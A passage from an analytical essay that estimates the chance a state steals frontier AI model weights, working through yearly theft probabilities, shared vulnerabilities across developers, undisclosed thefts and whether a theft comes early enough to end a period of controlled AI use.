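Larger surveys have mostly covered other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The highlights of its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, cover catastrophes, cybercrime and government limits on AI releases, but include no forecast of weight theft.

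### From a yearly chance to a total

Without a good published figure, the best one can do is to build an estimate and see which assumptions matter. If a state has a 20% chance of stealing a frontier model in any given year, the chance of a theft within two years is:

1 − 0.8² = 36%

Over five years the same yearly chance gives 67%. The chance of theft therefore depends heavily on how long controlled use would last, which in turn depends on the pace of AI progress. Forecasts of that pace vary and can change quickly. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of them current or former American officials, and found that 63% expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*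 reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

Slower progress gives thieves more time, but it also gives developers more time to improve their security. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 20% for two years and then falls to 3% because the developer has reached SL5. The chance of a theft over five years is then 42%, compared with 67% if the yearly chance had stayed at 20%.

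Even very good security can fail if attacks continue for long enough. A developer that just meets Dean's 95% standard in each two-month period has a 54% chance of keeping its weights for two years, or twelve periods (0.95^12). To raise that chance to 90%, it would need about a 99.1% chance of preventing theft in each period.

This calculation assumes that each two-month period carries an independent 5% risk, so it may overstate or understate the total. If the 5% is the chance that the defences contain a flaw the attacker would find at once, two months without a theft is good evidence that no such flaw exists, and the risk over two years stays close to 5%. If the attacker instead learns from each failure or slowly recruits an insider, the risk per period grows and the two-year total could exceed 46%.

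### How often states try

The yearly chance of theft is the chance that a state makes a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A 20% yearly chance could mean a 25% chance of an attempt that would succeed 80% of the time, or an attempt that is sure to happen but has a 20% chance of success. SL3 is not designed to stop a top-priority operation, so for such an operation against a developer at or just below SL3, the first case is more plausible and most of the uncertainty is about whether a state tries.

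Outsiders do not know how many times states have tried to steal a frontier model. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 23% after five attempts and 64% after twenty. Dean estimates that there are more than 100 standard state operations a year worldwide, against all kinds of targets, so twenty attempts on AI developers are possible, but nobody has shown that they are happening. The number may also rise suddenly, because a state waiting for a model worth stealing may do little for years and then make its main attempt within a few months. The chance of theft in a quiet year is therefore a poor guide to the chance in the year when models start to automate research.

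Noticing a failed theft attempt could lower the risk by prompting the developer to improve its security. Suppose the chance of theft is 20% a year, but if the first year passes without a theft, there is a 50% chance that the developer has noticed a failed attempt and improved its security enough to cut the second year's risk to 5%. The chance of a theft within two years then falls from 36% to 30%. This helps only if the developer notices a failed attempt before another succeeds. In *AI 2027*, a successful theft prompts the better security, so it protects only later models.

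### Several developers with similar weaknesses

A state has several developers it can target. Suppose three developers are each secure enough that a top-priority effort to steal a model would have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years. If the state makes such an effort against all three and the results are independent, the chance that it steals at least one model is between 1 − 0.9³ and 1 − 0.8³, or 27–49%.

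The results of theft attempts against different developers would probably not be independent, because developers buy similar chips, rent computing from some of the same cloud companies and run much of the same software. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* describes a paper documenting a security flaw that affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That flaw was relevant to distillation rather than weight theft, but the software that guards weights could also have a shared flaw.

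The table uses the weaker case, in which each developer has a 20% chance of losing a model. In the middle row, one shared flaw has a 10% chance of exposing all three developers, and the rest of each developer's risk comes from its own separate weaknesses.

| How the developers' risks are related | At least one model stolen | All three stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 0.8% |
| Partly shared | 37% | 10% |
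| Fully shared | 20% | 20% |

If developers share weaknesses, at least one theft becomes less likely, but the chance that every developer loses a model is much higher. The argument about controlled use holds if even one careless thief gets one good model, so the first column matters more. But the 49% is probably too high even if the developers' risks are independent, because a state can run only a handful of top-priority operations at a time, and a second or third developer may not have a model worth one.

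### Thefts that nobody discovers

Forecasters can check their estimates only against the thefts that come to light. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, and none has appeared since.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence about the true rate. If the public hears of only a quarter of thefts, a 20% annual chance of theft means a 5% annual chance of a publicly known one, and three years would pass without news 86% of the time. With a 5% annual chance of theft, three years would pass without news 96% of the time. These probabilities are so close that three years without news barely helps distinguish between the two rates.

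Undiscovered thefts also affect how to read the estimates. Ladish expected in February 2024 that thefts had already happened. If he was right and states were behind them, the workshop participants were asked to predict something that had already happened at least once. A market that depends on a public announcement can settle at "no" even if a state has the weights. If the chance of theft is 36% and a quarter of thefts become public in time, an accurate market on disclosure would show only 9%.

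### The chance of a theft in time

A theft can come too late to matter, or take a model that adds little to what anyone can download. Suppose that controlled use would otherwise last another two years, and that a theft matters only if it shortens that period by at least three months. The theft would then have to happen in the first 21 months. If the yearly chance of a theft is 20%, the chance of one in that time is 32%.

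The state also has to take the right model, and an unreleased research model may be better guarded than one on sale. Suppose 60% of thefts would take a research model that is still ahead of everything free to download. If the developer holds the model back for six months and open-weight models catch up four months after its release, as in the earlier examples, it stays ahead for ten months. A theft in the first seven months shortens controlled use by at least three months. If thefts are equally likely at any point in the ten months, 70% happen early enough to matter. The chance of a theft that matters is then 32% × 60% × 70%, or about 14%, compared with 36% for any theft.

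The next table repeats the calculation with lower and higher guesses.

| Yearly chance of any theft | Chance within 21 months | Takes a research model that is still ahead | Happens early enough | Chance of a theft that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 30% | 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 32% | 60% | 70% | 14% |
| 40% | 59% | 90% | 90% | 48% |

No published evidence rules out any of these rows. With security at or just below SL3, the first row would require states to refrain from theft almost entirely, either because they fear retaliation or because open-weight models and distillation meet their needs. The last row would require a leading state to treat the weights as a top priority already and to time the theft well. If developers waited longer to release their best models, or open-weight developers fell further behind, more thefts would count in every row.

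These figures estimate only the chance of theft. A theft would not end the period of controlled use if the state kept its copy secure and ran it carefully, and the developer kept its own precautions in place. If half of the thefts that matter led to careless use or a reckless race, the middle estimate would fall from 14% for theft to 7% for theft that ends controlled use.
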